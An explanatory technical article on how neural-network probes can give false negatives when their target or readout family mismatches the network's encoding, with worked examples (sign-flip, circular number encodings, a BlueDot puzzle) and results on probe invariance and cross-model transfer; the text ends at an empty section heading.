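# Pitfalls of Probing Neural Networks with Mismatched Encoding Assumptions

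## Probes, encodings and what a failed probe shows

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, want to know what those numbers represent. One of their oldest tools, and one that needs relatively little compute, is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the intermediate numbers while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe predicts the quantity well, the numbers contain information about it. A poor score does not establish that the information is missing, because a probe can find a quantity only if it is encoded in a form the probe's designers allowed for.

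### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result on. An activation is the list, or vector, that a layer produces at a given position for a given input. In a language model, each position corresponds to a token (a word or part of one), and the vector may contain thousands of numbers.

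Most language models are transformers, and researchers who probe a transformer usually take its activations from the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this stream as a channel that all the model's components share. Each position has a running vector, which starts as a code for the token. Every layer then makes two additions to it. An attention module mostly brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, transforms what it finds at that one position. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$ is

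$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token code plus everything the components have added so far, and what an early layer adds can remain available to later ones. No operation in the stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the 417th number to mean anything by itself. A quantity may lie along any direction in the space, as a weighted mix of all the coordinates, and a probe has to be trained to find that mix.

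### How researchers train and score a probe

The researcher starts with a variable that the network might represent, such as the part of speech of a word, the colour of a disc on a board or the value of a number. She runs the network on thousands of inputs for which she knows the variable's value, saves the activations at one layer and position, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the value from the activations. She then scores the probe on inputs it was not trained on. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a machine without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes for the image's class had an error rate of 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

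Researchers commonly score probes by accuracy, AUC or R². Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe gets right. AUC, used for yes-or-no variables, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. R², used for numerical variables, is the share of the variable's variance that the predictions account for, so a probe that always guessed the average would get 0. All three scores depend on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method.

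### One hour, three encodings

An encoding is a rule that maps a variable's values to activations, and one variable can have many encodings. For example, a network could represent the hour $h$ on a clock face, counted from 0 to 11, as a single number. It could also use twelve units, exactly one of which is on, or the coordinates of the clock hand's tip, $(\sin(2\pi h/12), \cos(2\pi h/12))$. Each encoding determines the hour exactly, so the other two can be computed from it.

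The designer of a probe must choose a target and a readout family. The target is the form in which the probe must output the variable, such as the hour as a number or as one of twelve labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the target need not be a category, although it is often described as one. The readout family is the class of functions that the probe may use, such as linear functions, quadratics or small neural networks. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the coordinates and adds constants, $Wh + b$; if the target is a label, it picks the label with the highest result. The table gives the best score that any linear probe can reach on each of the three encodings when all twelve hours are equally common and there is no noise.

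| Encoding | Three o'clock | Hour as a number (R²) | Which of twelve hours (accuracy) | Odd or even (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 58% |
| Twelve switches | fourth switch on | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Clock hand | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 100% | 58% |

A linear probe predicts the first target poorly from the clock-hand encoding because 11 and 0 are neighbours on the dial but far apart as numbers, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates can reproduce that jump. Odd and even hours alternate both along the line and around the dial, so a single straight cut classifies at most seven of the twelve correctly. The encoding in every row still contains all the information needed to identify the hour.

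The low scores are cases of encoding mismatch, in which the probe's target or readout family does not fit the network's encoding. A researcher who concluded from one of them that the network does not represent the hour would have a false negative, a finding that a variable is absent when the network does represent it. Changing either the target or the readout can fix the mismatch. For the clock hand, having the probe predict one of twelve labels instead of a number raises the score from 0.63 to perfect with the same linear readout. For odd and even, a small neural network would succeed as the readout with the same target. Because 0.63 is mediocre but well above zero, a false negative may well look like a variable that the network represents only vaguely.

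### What a failure refutes

A probe tests two claims together, that the representation contains the variable and that the variable is encoded in the form the probe assumes. If both are true and the researcher has enough data, the probe succeeds. If it fails despite enough data, at least one claim is false, but the failure does not show which. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) applies the same idea statistically. It treats a representation and a probe as one hypothesis and compares such pairs by how well they account for the labels.

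The point becomes sharper in the formal definition that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose. A network represents a variable linearly, at a given location and over a given set of inputs, if there are weights $W$ and constants $b$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $y(x)$ is the variable in the chosen target form and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. A failed linear probe is evidence against that statement. It is evidence that no linear readout works for this target, in this place, on these inputs. Quadratic readouts, other targets and other layers do not appear in the formula at all.

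Information theory leads to the same place. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information $I(T;R)$, which measures how much the activation $R$ reduces one's uncertainty about the variable $T$. What a probe $q$ delivers is a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

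Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the variable before seeing the activation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction error in the same units. The gap between the two sides is how far the probe's predictions are from the best predictions the activation permits. A bad probe gives a low value for the lower bound, and the activation could contain any amount of information above it.

Researchers have sometimes inferred from a probe's low accuracy that the information is absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a probe's error would remain high if the information were absent. That is right for a sound probe, but high error does not imply that the information is absent. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did make this inference in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'*, writing that low accuracy suggests the network's state does not represent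 the information. Belinkov quotes them alongside Adi and colleagues, who added that the property might be there in a form of no practical use. By 2026 the caution had become official advice, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of a probe.

### Why linear probes became the default

For years, people worried most about the opposite error, a false positive. A probe can produce one by computing the variable itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct answer to a sum even when the language model got it wrong, but other probes could also recover the two numbers being added, almost perfectly, in early layers. The successful probes may therefore have learned to add, although the paper describes it as more plausible that they refined a partial answer already present. A probe may also find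 information that is present but that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can extract a property with high accuracy from networks whose task did not require it.

Flexible probes make the first problem worse. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and their MLP probe 97.3%, but the MLP probe also learned random labels for words with 92.8% accuracy, against 71.2% for the linear one. Pimentel and colleagues proved, on the mild assumption that no two words in context ever get the same vector, that the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model, contain exactly as much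 information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. In that sense, nearly every property of the input is present throughout the network, so its presence alone is not an interesting finding.

Researchers restricted probes to linear ones so that calling information "encoded" would mean more than that some probe could extract it. Alain and Bengio compared a picture of a lion with the same file shown as raw digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema chose a linear probe because they wanted it to read out a result, not carry out complex computations itself. These are good reasons to trust a linear probe's success, but they don't help interpret its failure. A network is highly nonlinear, so its later layers can use information in forms that a weighted sum cannot recover. *The Cognitive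 Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) notes that linear probes detect only what is linearly encoded. The usual theoretical argument for expecting linear encoding is that a classifier's output step is linear, so training must make the classes linearly separable just before it. Alain and Bengio add that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite practical conclusion, that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the field still disagrees on whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available.

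Both errors can occur in one experiment. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which steer a language model towards a particular task when added to its activations. Two decoders that pass the activation through the model's own output layer, one of them after a learned adjustment, could decode the answer in 62 of 72 combinations of model and task. An MLP probe recovered it in 5 more, where the simpler decoders alone would have given false negatives. The same probe also appeared to decode the colour of objects in all six models, but a control showed that it could do as well on random labels. In the last 5 combinations, every decoder failed although the function vectors still steered the output.

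In other cases, the choice of probe matters only under some conditions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear and MLP probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The two did about equally well under standard decoding. But when the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, the linear probe's AUC was 0.64 and the MLP's was 0.76 in one setting. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the signal had survived in nonlinear form. A researcher using only the linear probe would have seen a weak signal without being able to tell why.

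Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This has some merit if the question is whether the network relies on a property, since a network may encode a property without relying on it but cannot rely on one it doesn't encode. However, the argument holds only if the property is really absent, which a failed linear probe alone cannot guarantee.

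### The linear representation hypothesis

Trusting a linear probe's failure requires a general fact about how networks encode information. The linear representation hypothesis proposes one: features are directions in activation space. A feature, loosely, is any property of the input that a network represents. Under this hypothesis, the amount of a feature is how far the activation extends along its direction, and adding more of that direction strengthens the feature. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and follow a later distinction between a weak form, in which some features are linear directions, and a strong form, in which all of them are. Under the strong form, an activation is approximately a sum, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, of directions $\phi_i$ in amounts $\alpha_i$.

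Ample evidence supports the weak form. Researchers have found directions for many features, including the sentiment of a film review and the latitude and longitude of places. The strong form faces apparent counterexamples. Lee and colleagues cite work in which one kind of network encodes a token's position as concentric shells, and two language models represent days of the week on a circle. These cases are not conclusive, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear. The paper adds that there is still no consensus on how to state the hypothesis.

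The weak form is enough to make a linear probe worth trying. Concluding from the probe's failure that a variable is absent requires the strong form, or at least some reason to think the network would represent that particular variable linearly if it had it. Even the strong form may not be enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, a condition on how the network builds its activations, from linear accessibility, a condition on what a linear probe can recover, and finds that the first does not imply the second. For example, when a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions, their directions overlap, so a weighted sum that picks up one feature also picks up bits of others.

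### Two wrong conclusions

The first mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the network lacks the variable. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. It examined Cloe, a model converted so that each weight takes one of only three values, and asked whether the conversion had destroyed the model's specialist knowledge or only cut it off from the output. A linear probe on the final layer picked the right answer to four-way exam questions 43.76% of the time on the original model but 26.19% on the converted one, where guessing would give 25%. The paper concluded that the information was substantially absent. It had run a positive control, a test on a quantity known to be present, in which the probe scored 100% on artificial activations with the answer in linear form and about chance on artificial activations without it. Neither test had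 the answer in another form, so the control could not rule out that the conversion had changed the encoding. The result does support a narrower conclusion. Because the output step is linear, knowledge that is not linearly readable at the last layer is of little use to the model's answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) words such findings better, saying that low accuracy means the information is either not captured or not linearly accessible. Sometimes the fault lies in the probe's target instead. For example, researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello for whether each disc was black or white, when they should have probed for whether it belonged to the player about to move.

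The second mistake is to conclude from different probe scores that two networks compute differently. Suppose two networks both add three hours to a time, one by rotating a clock hand a quarter turn and the other by moving the active switch three places along. A linear probe for the hour as a number would score 0.63 on the first and 1.00 on the second. The gap comes from how each network encodes the hour, and both may still carry out the same steps on it. Barez and colleagues find better support for the claim that separately trained networks converge on similar algorithms than for the claim that their internal representations converge. If they are right, such gaps should be common. Finding out whether the steps differ requires examining how the networks use the value, for instance by swapping part of the activations between two runs and checking the output.

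Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema's experiment shows how the second mistake could happen. They trained networks on spelled-out arithmetic such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)". One type of network had a tree-shaped design that made it solve the inner brackets first. The other, a gated recurrent network, read the words in order, and nobody knew what procedure it had learned. If it worked bracket by bracket, then after "three" it should hold −1, the value of the current bracket; if it kept a running total, it should hold 6. Linear probes trained for the running total produced values that correlated with the true ones at 0.95. For the bracket values the correlation was only 0.52, and the researchers judged it unlikely that the network was solving brackets recursively with a stack of stored results. The first correlation is good evidence that the network keeps something like a running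 total, but the second is much weaker evidence against the stack. The researchers justified using a linear probe on the grounds that the network's output layer reads the hidden state directly. That reasoning applies far better to the running total than to half-finished results, which only the network's own nonlinear computations would need to use.

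## How a wrong encoding assumption hides a quantity

For simple encodings, one can calculate exactly how poorly a probe scores on a quantity that the activations fully contain, and the score can be as low as chance.

### A sign that flips

Consider a board game with black and white discs, and one square that has a disc on it. Let $r$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Suppose a network writes $r$ along a direction $u$ and $s$ along a direction $w$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1:

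$$h = r\,u + s\,w.$$

The disc's colour, $a$, is +1 for black and −1 for white. It equals the product $rs$.

| Disc belongs to | About to move | $r$ | $s$ | Colour $a = rs$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| opponent | black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| player to move | white | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| opponent | white | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the four rows are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with both stored variables, because

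$$\mathbb{E}[a\,r] = \mathbb{E}[r^2 s] = \mathbb{E}[s] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}[r s^2] = \mathbb{E}[r] = 0.$$

A linear probe can only output $c\cdot h + b = (c\cdot u)\,r + (c\cdot w)\,s + b$, which has zero covariance with $a$ for any weights $c$. The best least-squares prediction is therefore 0 for every disc, with an R² of 0. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe on a yes-or-no label, also ends with zero weights and gives every disc a probability of one half, and more data would not help either method.

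The four activations form a square, with the two black discs at opposite corners. Each colour's positions are symmetric about the centre, so every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A straight line can still separate one corner from the other three, two of which have the opposite colour, so a well-placed threshold classifies three of the four positions correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the activations partially represent colour.

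Any of three changes makes the probe perfectly accurate. A linear probe for $r$ succeeds because $u\cdot h = r$. A linear probe for colour also succeeds if it is trained and tested only on black's turns, where $a = r$. On white's turns, that probe would get every disc wrong, so reversing its output would make every answer correct. The quadratic readout $(u\cdot h)(w\cdot h) = rs$ gives the colour on every turn.

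The exact cancellation depends on the probing dataset. If it were black's turn in 60% of the examples, $\mathbb{E}[ar]$ would be 0.2, and the best linear prediction would be $0.2r$. This prediction has an R² of 0.04 and the right sign for 60% of discs. The researcher would see a weak signal whose strength depended on the mix of examples, not on how well the network represented colour.

This is close to what happened with the Othello network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so the encoding of a black disc switches between odd and even moves. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe for colour trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly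 perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on the others with its output flipped. He calls the encoding a "pathological example for linear probes" and speculates that an earlier nonlinear probe had succeeded by extracting and combining the two linear features.

A single extra neuron can make the colour linearly readable. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One that receives $r + s$ outputs 2 when both are +1 and 0 in the other three rows, so

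$$rs = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r+s) - r - s - 1.$$

A linear probe given this neuron along with $r$ and $s$ recovers the colour exactly. Wide layers contain many such neurons, even by chance. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled pairs of numbers with a fixed random transformation and passed the result through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the original pair with an R² of nearly 1. They present this as a reason to distrust a linear probe's success. For the same reason, a linear probe may fail at one layer and succeed at the next even if the network learned nothing about the variable between those layers.

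### A number on a circle

The clock-hand encoding from the previous section has a general form. Let $v$ be a whole number from 0 to $n-1$, with all values equally common, and let the network write it as

$$h = \big(\cos(2\pi k v/n),\ \sin(2\pi k v/n)\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the point goes around the circle as $v$ runs through its range. In the clock example, $n = 12$ and $k = 1$. If $k$ and $n$ have no common factor greater than 1, each value of $v$ has its own point, so the activation determines $v$.

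How well can a weighted sum of the two coordinates predict $v$ as a number? For $k$ below $n/2$, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the two are uncorrelated. Their contributions to R² therefore simply add up:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,\cos)^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(v,\sin)^2}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{n^2-1}{12}.$$

Complex numbers give both covariances at once. Put $z = e^{2\pi i k/n}$ and $S = \sum_{v=0}^{n-1} v z^v$. The covariances are the real and imaginary parts of $S/n$. Multiplying $S$ by $z$ and subtracting $S$ leaves

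$$(z-1)S = (n-1)z^n - (z + z^2 + \dots + z^{n-1}) = (n-1) + 1 = n,$$

because $z^n = 1$ and the $n$ powers of $z$, including $z^0 = 1$, sum to zero. Since $|z-1| = 2\sin(\pi k/n)$, the squared covariances sum to $1/(4\sin^2(\pi k/n))$, and

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi k/n)}.$$

For $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, this gives the clock's 0.63. For $n = 100$, it gives 0.61 when $k = 1$, 0.15 when $k = 2$ and 0.013 when $k = 7$. When $n$ is large compared with $k$, R² is roughly $0.61/k^2$. The prediction is a wave with $k$ cycles and $v$ is a steady ramp, so the fit gets worse as $k$ increases. The contributions from different values of $k$ add, but extra circles help little if $k$ is large for all of them. For a network that used $k = 7$, 19 and 31 together, R² would be only about 0.015.

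However, a linear readout can recover $v$ without error from the single circle with $k = 7$. Let $c_j$ be the point on the circle that stands for the value $j$, and give each candidate the score

$$c_j \cdot h = \cos\big(2\pi k (v-j)/n\big).$$

This score equals 1 when $j = v$ and is smaller for every other candidate, so the highest score identifies the value. Each score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, which is what a linear probe computes when its target is one of a hundred labels. The mistake was using a single number as the target.

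The argument works for shapes other than circles. Suppose the activation $h$ depends on $v$ alone, with a different point $c_j$ for each value. Choosing the point nearest to $h$ means minimizing $|h|^2 - 2c_j\cdot h + |c_j|^2$. The first term is the same for all candidates, so the comparison is linear in $h$. With one label per value, a linear probe can therefore fail only if something besides $v$ moves the activation, such as noise or another variable like whose turn it is. When a label covers several values, a linear probe can fail even without such interference. The linear probe failed on odd and even hours because each label covered six points spread around the dial.

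Using labels also has drawbacks. With a hundred values on one circle, the highest score is 1 and the second-highest is 0.998, so a little noise causes errors. When $k = 7$, these errors are also large, because the neighbours of a point on the circle stand for numbers 43 away (counting 0 as the successor of 99). A label probe also needs training examples of every value. A probe that predicts the cosine and sine would not, but the researcher would have to guess $k$ or try every possible value. Stricter tests of linear structure do not help either. Kutluozen and colleagues propose several, including one that measures how much of the activations' variance the variable accounts for, and note that a variable encoded faithfully along a curve would score low on all of them.

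Language models appear to use a mixed encoding for numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the activation for a number as a generalized helix, which combines a linear term with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For the numbers 0 to 99, the formula above implies that a linear probe would reach an R² of about 0.62 from the circles alone. With the linear term included and no noise, the same probe would reach an R² of 1, however small that term was. A researcher's impression of how well the model represents numbers could therefore depend largely on one direction out of thousands.

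### A feature in the size of a projection

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* asked people to find a quantity that linear probes miss. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, had trained a network to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. The network takes a 384-number summary of the text from a fixed language model and passes it through a five-layer MLP. In the 64-number output of one layer, seven of the features each lie along a single direction, and the eighth does not.

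At that layer, linear probes for seven features have AUCs of at least 0.995. For the eighth feature, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe has an AUC of 0.487, while a small neural network probe has an AUC of 0.987. Everything the output depends on must pass through this layer, and the probed network answers the country question correctly more than 95% of the time, so the layer must contain the information. Researchers can rarely be sure of this when their probe misses a variable.

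Simple explanations do not account for the country label. It is not a logical combination of two other labels. In 63 tests of "and", "or" and "exactly one of", the best match was 51.2%. The texts with a country also do not cluster around a point of their own, and assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages is right only 49.5% of the time. Activations for texts with a country tend to be shorter, but length alone has an AUC of only 0.79.

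A quadratic probe does much better, with an AUC of 0.973 when restricted to the eight directions in which the activations vary most. It includes a term $h^\top A h$, which is a weighted sum of squared projections onto the eigenvectors of $A$. One eigenvector has more than three times the weight of the next, and its cosine with the food direction is 0.87. The squared projection onto the food direction predicts country by itself, with an AUC of 0.976. The projection is positive when the text mentions food and negative when it does not, and it is near zero, with either sign, when the text mentions a country.

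A small model shows why the linear probe was at chance. Let $f = \pm1$ stand for food and $g = \pm1$ for country, and let the projection be

$$p = f\,(\beta - \gamma g), \qquad \beta > \gamma > 0.$$

The sign of $p$ is $f$, and its size is smaller when $g = +1$. In the data, the four combinations of food and country were almost equally common, with between 365 and 386 texts each. With equal numbers, $\mathbb{E}[p\,g] = 0$, so a linear probe for country gets nothing from $p$. Squaring removes $f$:

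$$p^2 = \beta^2 + \gamma^2 - 2\beta\gamma\, g,$$

which is linear in $g$.

Multiplying out the first formula gives $p = \beta f - \gamma fg$. The second term is a product, so the network encodes country relative to food, much as the Othello network encodes colour relative to the player to move. Multiplying the relevant projection by the sign for food should therefore make country linearly readable, and when one solver tried this, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%. Conversely, the disc's colour in the sign-flip example is also encoded in the size of a projection, because the projection of $h$ on the diagonal $(u+w)/\sqrt2$ is $(r+s)/\sqrt2$, and its square is $1 + a$.

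The network uses this encoding. Another solver found the same pattern in a plane, with the activations for country texts near the centre and the rest farther out. The solver then moved activations within that plane. Moving the activations for texts without a country inwards changed the network's answer about countries 82.1% of the time, and moving those for texts with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases.

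The failure was also confined to one layer. A linear probe for country was 99% accurate one layer earlier and 96% accurate one layer later. Just before the ReLU step, a linear copy of country was still present, almost entirely in 53 neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text. ReLU then set those negative values to zero. BlueDot built the network as a puzzle, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces such an encoding, but it does show that probing only one layer can produce a false negative.

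### Networks with the same outputs

In the examples so far, changing the encoding changed the probe's score. Some changes of encoding cannot do this, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out which ones matter at the end of a network. They start from two networks that give every possible output the same score on every input. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the final hidden state of the first network, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $\Lambda$ be the matrix that turns it into output scores, $\Lambda\gamma(x)$. Write $\gamma_*$ and $\Lambda_*$ for the second network. Their theorem assumes that both final states have $d$ numbers, that the first network's states span all $d$ dimensions and that both matrices have rank $d$, so that no direction in the state is invisible in the scores. If

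$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad\text{for every input } x,$$

then there is exactly one invertible matrix $G$ for which $\gamma_*(x) = G\gamma(x)$.

Because $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, the second network's state is a linear function of its scores. The first network has the same scores, which are a linear function of its own state, so a linear map $G$ takes the first network's state to the second's. The rank condition on $\Lambda$ makes $G$ invertible. If the output step also adds constants, the states may differ by a shift as well, which gives the affine map $\gamma_*(x) = G\gamma(x) + b$.

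So if a linear probe reads a variable from the first network's final state, another linear probe can make identical predictions from the second network's. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the mean squared difference between the two networks' scores is at most $\varepsilon^2$, some linear map matches the states with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the second network's scores respond to changes in its final state along the direction that affects them least, so the guarantee is weak when $\sigma$ is tiny.

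Equal scores are a much stronger requirement than equal answers. For example, two networks might both always name the right hour on a clock but score the hours differently. One ends with the two coordinates of the hand and scores each hour by a dot product, while the other ends with twelve switches and scores each hour 1 or 0. No invertible map connects their final states, because one has two dimensions and the other has twelve. The rank condition also excludes networks with too few outputs. If a network has 64 numbers in its final state and only eight outputs, its output matrix has rank eight at most, which leaves at least 56 dimensions unconstrained.

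### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

An affine map can make a single-neuron probe fail. Suppose one neuron holds $r$ and another holds $s$, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The neurons now hold $(r+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(r-s)/\sqrt2$. The best single neuron now predicts $r$ with an R² of 0.5, down from 1 before the rotation. A linear probe still scores 1, because it can add the two neurons. If a rotation distributed $r$ evenly over 512 neurons of equal variance, the best single neuron would have an R² of 1/512.

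Restricting a probe to a few terms creates the same weakness. Lee and Kondor fitted two quadratic probes to a target that was quadratic in 64 coordinates. One probe could use every square and product, while the other could use only the 50 that correlated best with the target. They then applied 20 random affine maps to the activations. The full probe could be rewritten exactly for the new coordinates, and its predictions changed by no more than about one part in a hundred billion. The 50-term probe fell to an R² of −18.3, far worse than guessing the average, though the test was harsh because the probe had to keep the same 50 slots and could not choose new terms.

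Their second theorem identifies the families that are safe in this respect. It applies to finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, in which every function is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. If such a family contains more than the zero function and is stable under every invertible affine map, it consists of exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-one case. Polynomials qualify because substituting $Gh + b$ into a quadratic, for example, gives another quadratic. A family containing $\sin(x)$ does not, because rescaling the input would require it to contain $\sin(2x)$, $\sin(3x)$ and so on, and no finite list generates them all.

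Probes other than polynomials can also be coordinate-independent. For example, an MLP with a fixed number of neurons can absorb any affine map into its first layer. The theorem doesn't cover these MLPs because it requires the probes to form a linear space, and the sum of two such MLPs generally needs twice as many neurons. Requiring a linear space is one way to keep the probe simple, but a researcher could reasonably limit complexity by other means.

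In practice, though, MLP probes were much less stable than linear or quadratic ones. Lee and Kondor took activations from the smallest of three models in Pythia, a family of open language models, and reduced them to 29 coordinates. They then changed those coordinates at random 20 times and retrained each probe after every change. The standard deviation of AUC across the changes was 0.0008 for the linear probe, 0.0040 for the full quadratic probe and 0.1883 for the MLP. The theorem covers what a family of probes can express, not whether training finds the right member. If training penalizes large weights, even a linear probe can miss a direction that a change of coordinates has shrunk.

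### When a higher degree helps

A nonlinear change of encoding can hide a variable from every linear probe, but an affine change of coordinates cannot. Lee and Kondor tested the sign-flip case by writing two ±1 variables into 64 coordinates with a random affine map and probing for whether the two were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, about the same as guessing (0.5), while a quadratic probe scored 1.000.

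Quadratic probes can fail in the same way. In another test, Lee and Kondor placed $2N$ points evenly around a circle and labelled them alternately. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree $N-1$ performed at chance, while polynomials of degree $N$ were at least 98.5% accurate. Odd and even hours on a clock face are the case $N = 6$, so linear, quadratic and higher-degree probes up to degree five would all give false negatives.

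Lee and Kondor also tested a target from ordinary language, whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the label is again a product of two signs. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features on the activations of three Pythia models, applied them to a subject and a verb, and gave the 60 scores to a second probe. The table shows the AUC of three versions of this second probe. The one-product version can multiply one weighted sum by another and add a linear part.

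| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product | Gain over linear, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The experiment shows that a linear probe can do poorly on a quantity that depends on its inputs in a simple way. But the gains are not evidence that Pythia itself encodes agreement as a product, because the label was defined as a product, the subject's and verb's activations came from different positions, and linear probes had already extracted the grammatical number of each.

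The full quadratic probe did worse than the one-product version, although it can express everything that version can. It overfitted, reaching an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of activation coordinates, so the problem gets worse in larger models. For the simpler question of whether a word is singular or plural, a linear probe on 512 coordinates scored 0.919 after 38 seconds of training, while a full quadratic probe with 131,841 coefficients scored 0.917 after 44 minutes.

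*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found a similar drawback when it used probes to detect bias in language models from samples of 300. Across 72 settings, an MLP probe's AUC was typically 0.015 lower than the linear probe's, and it was better by more than 0.005 in only four settings. The paper recommends a nonlinear probe only where the linear one falls measurably short of the score that its theory predicts. When data are scarce, a low linear score is therefore weak evidence of a nonlinear encoding, and an MLP that also fails on a few hundred examples adds little evidence that the variable is absent.

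### Moving a probe to another model

If a linear map relates two models' encodings of a set of variables, a researcher should be able to train probes on one model and use them on the other without new labels. Lee and Kondor stack the weights of several probes into a matrix $W$. Changes to the activation that $W$ sends to zero don't affect any probe's score, so they discard those directions. They prove that if linear probes on the two models produce the same set of scores on the same inputs, an invertible linear map relates the remaining parts of the activations. In practice, they run unlabelled texts through both models and fit the map to the pairs of activations.

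Eleven probes were moved from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. On Mistral, the AUC was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for attempts to bypass a model's safety training. On a model with random weights, it was 0.51 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity. The sentiment result is stronger evidence of a shared encoding than the toxicity result, because a classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.83 on sentiment and 0.90 on toxicity.

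Poor transfer can also be a false negative. Lee and Kondor tested violations of privacy, a concept whose probe they had left out. Transfer to a smaller Qwen model gave an AUC of 0.68 when they kept only the directions visible to the other probes, and 0.95 when they aligned the full activations. The smaller model represented the concept well, but mostly in directions that the first method had discarded. They regard the drop as a useful sign that the set of probes does not cover the concept, but it would be a mistake to read it as a difference between the models.

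### Before the final layer

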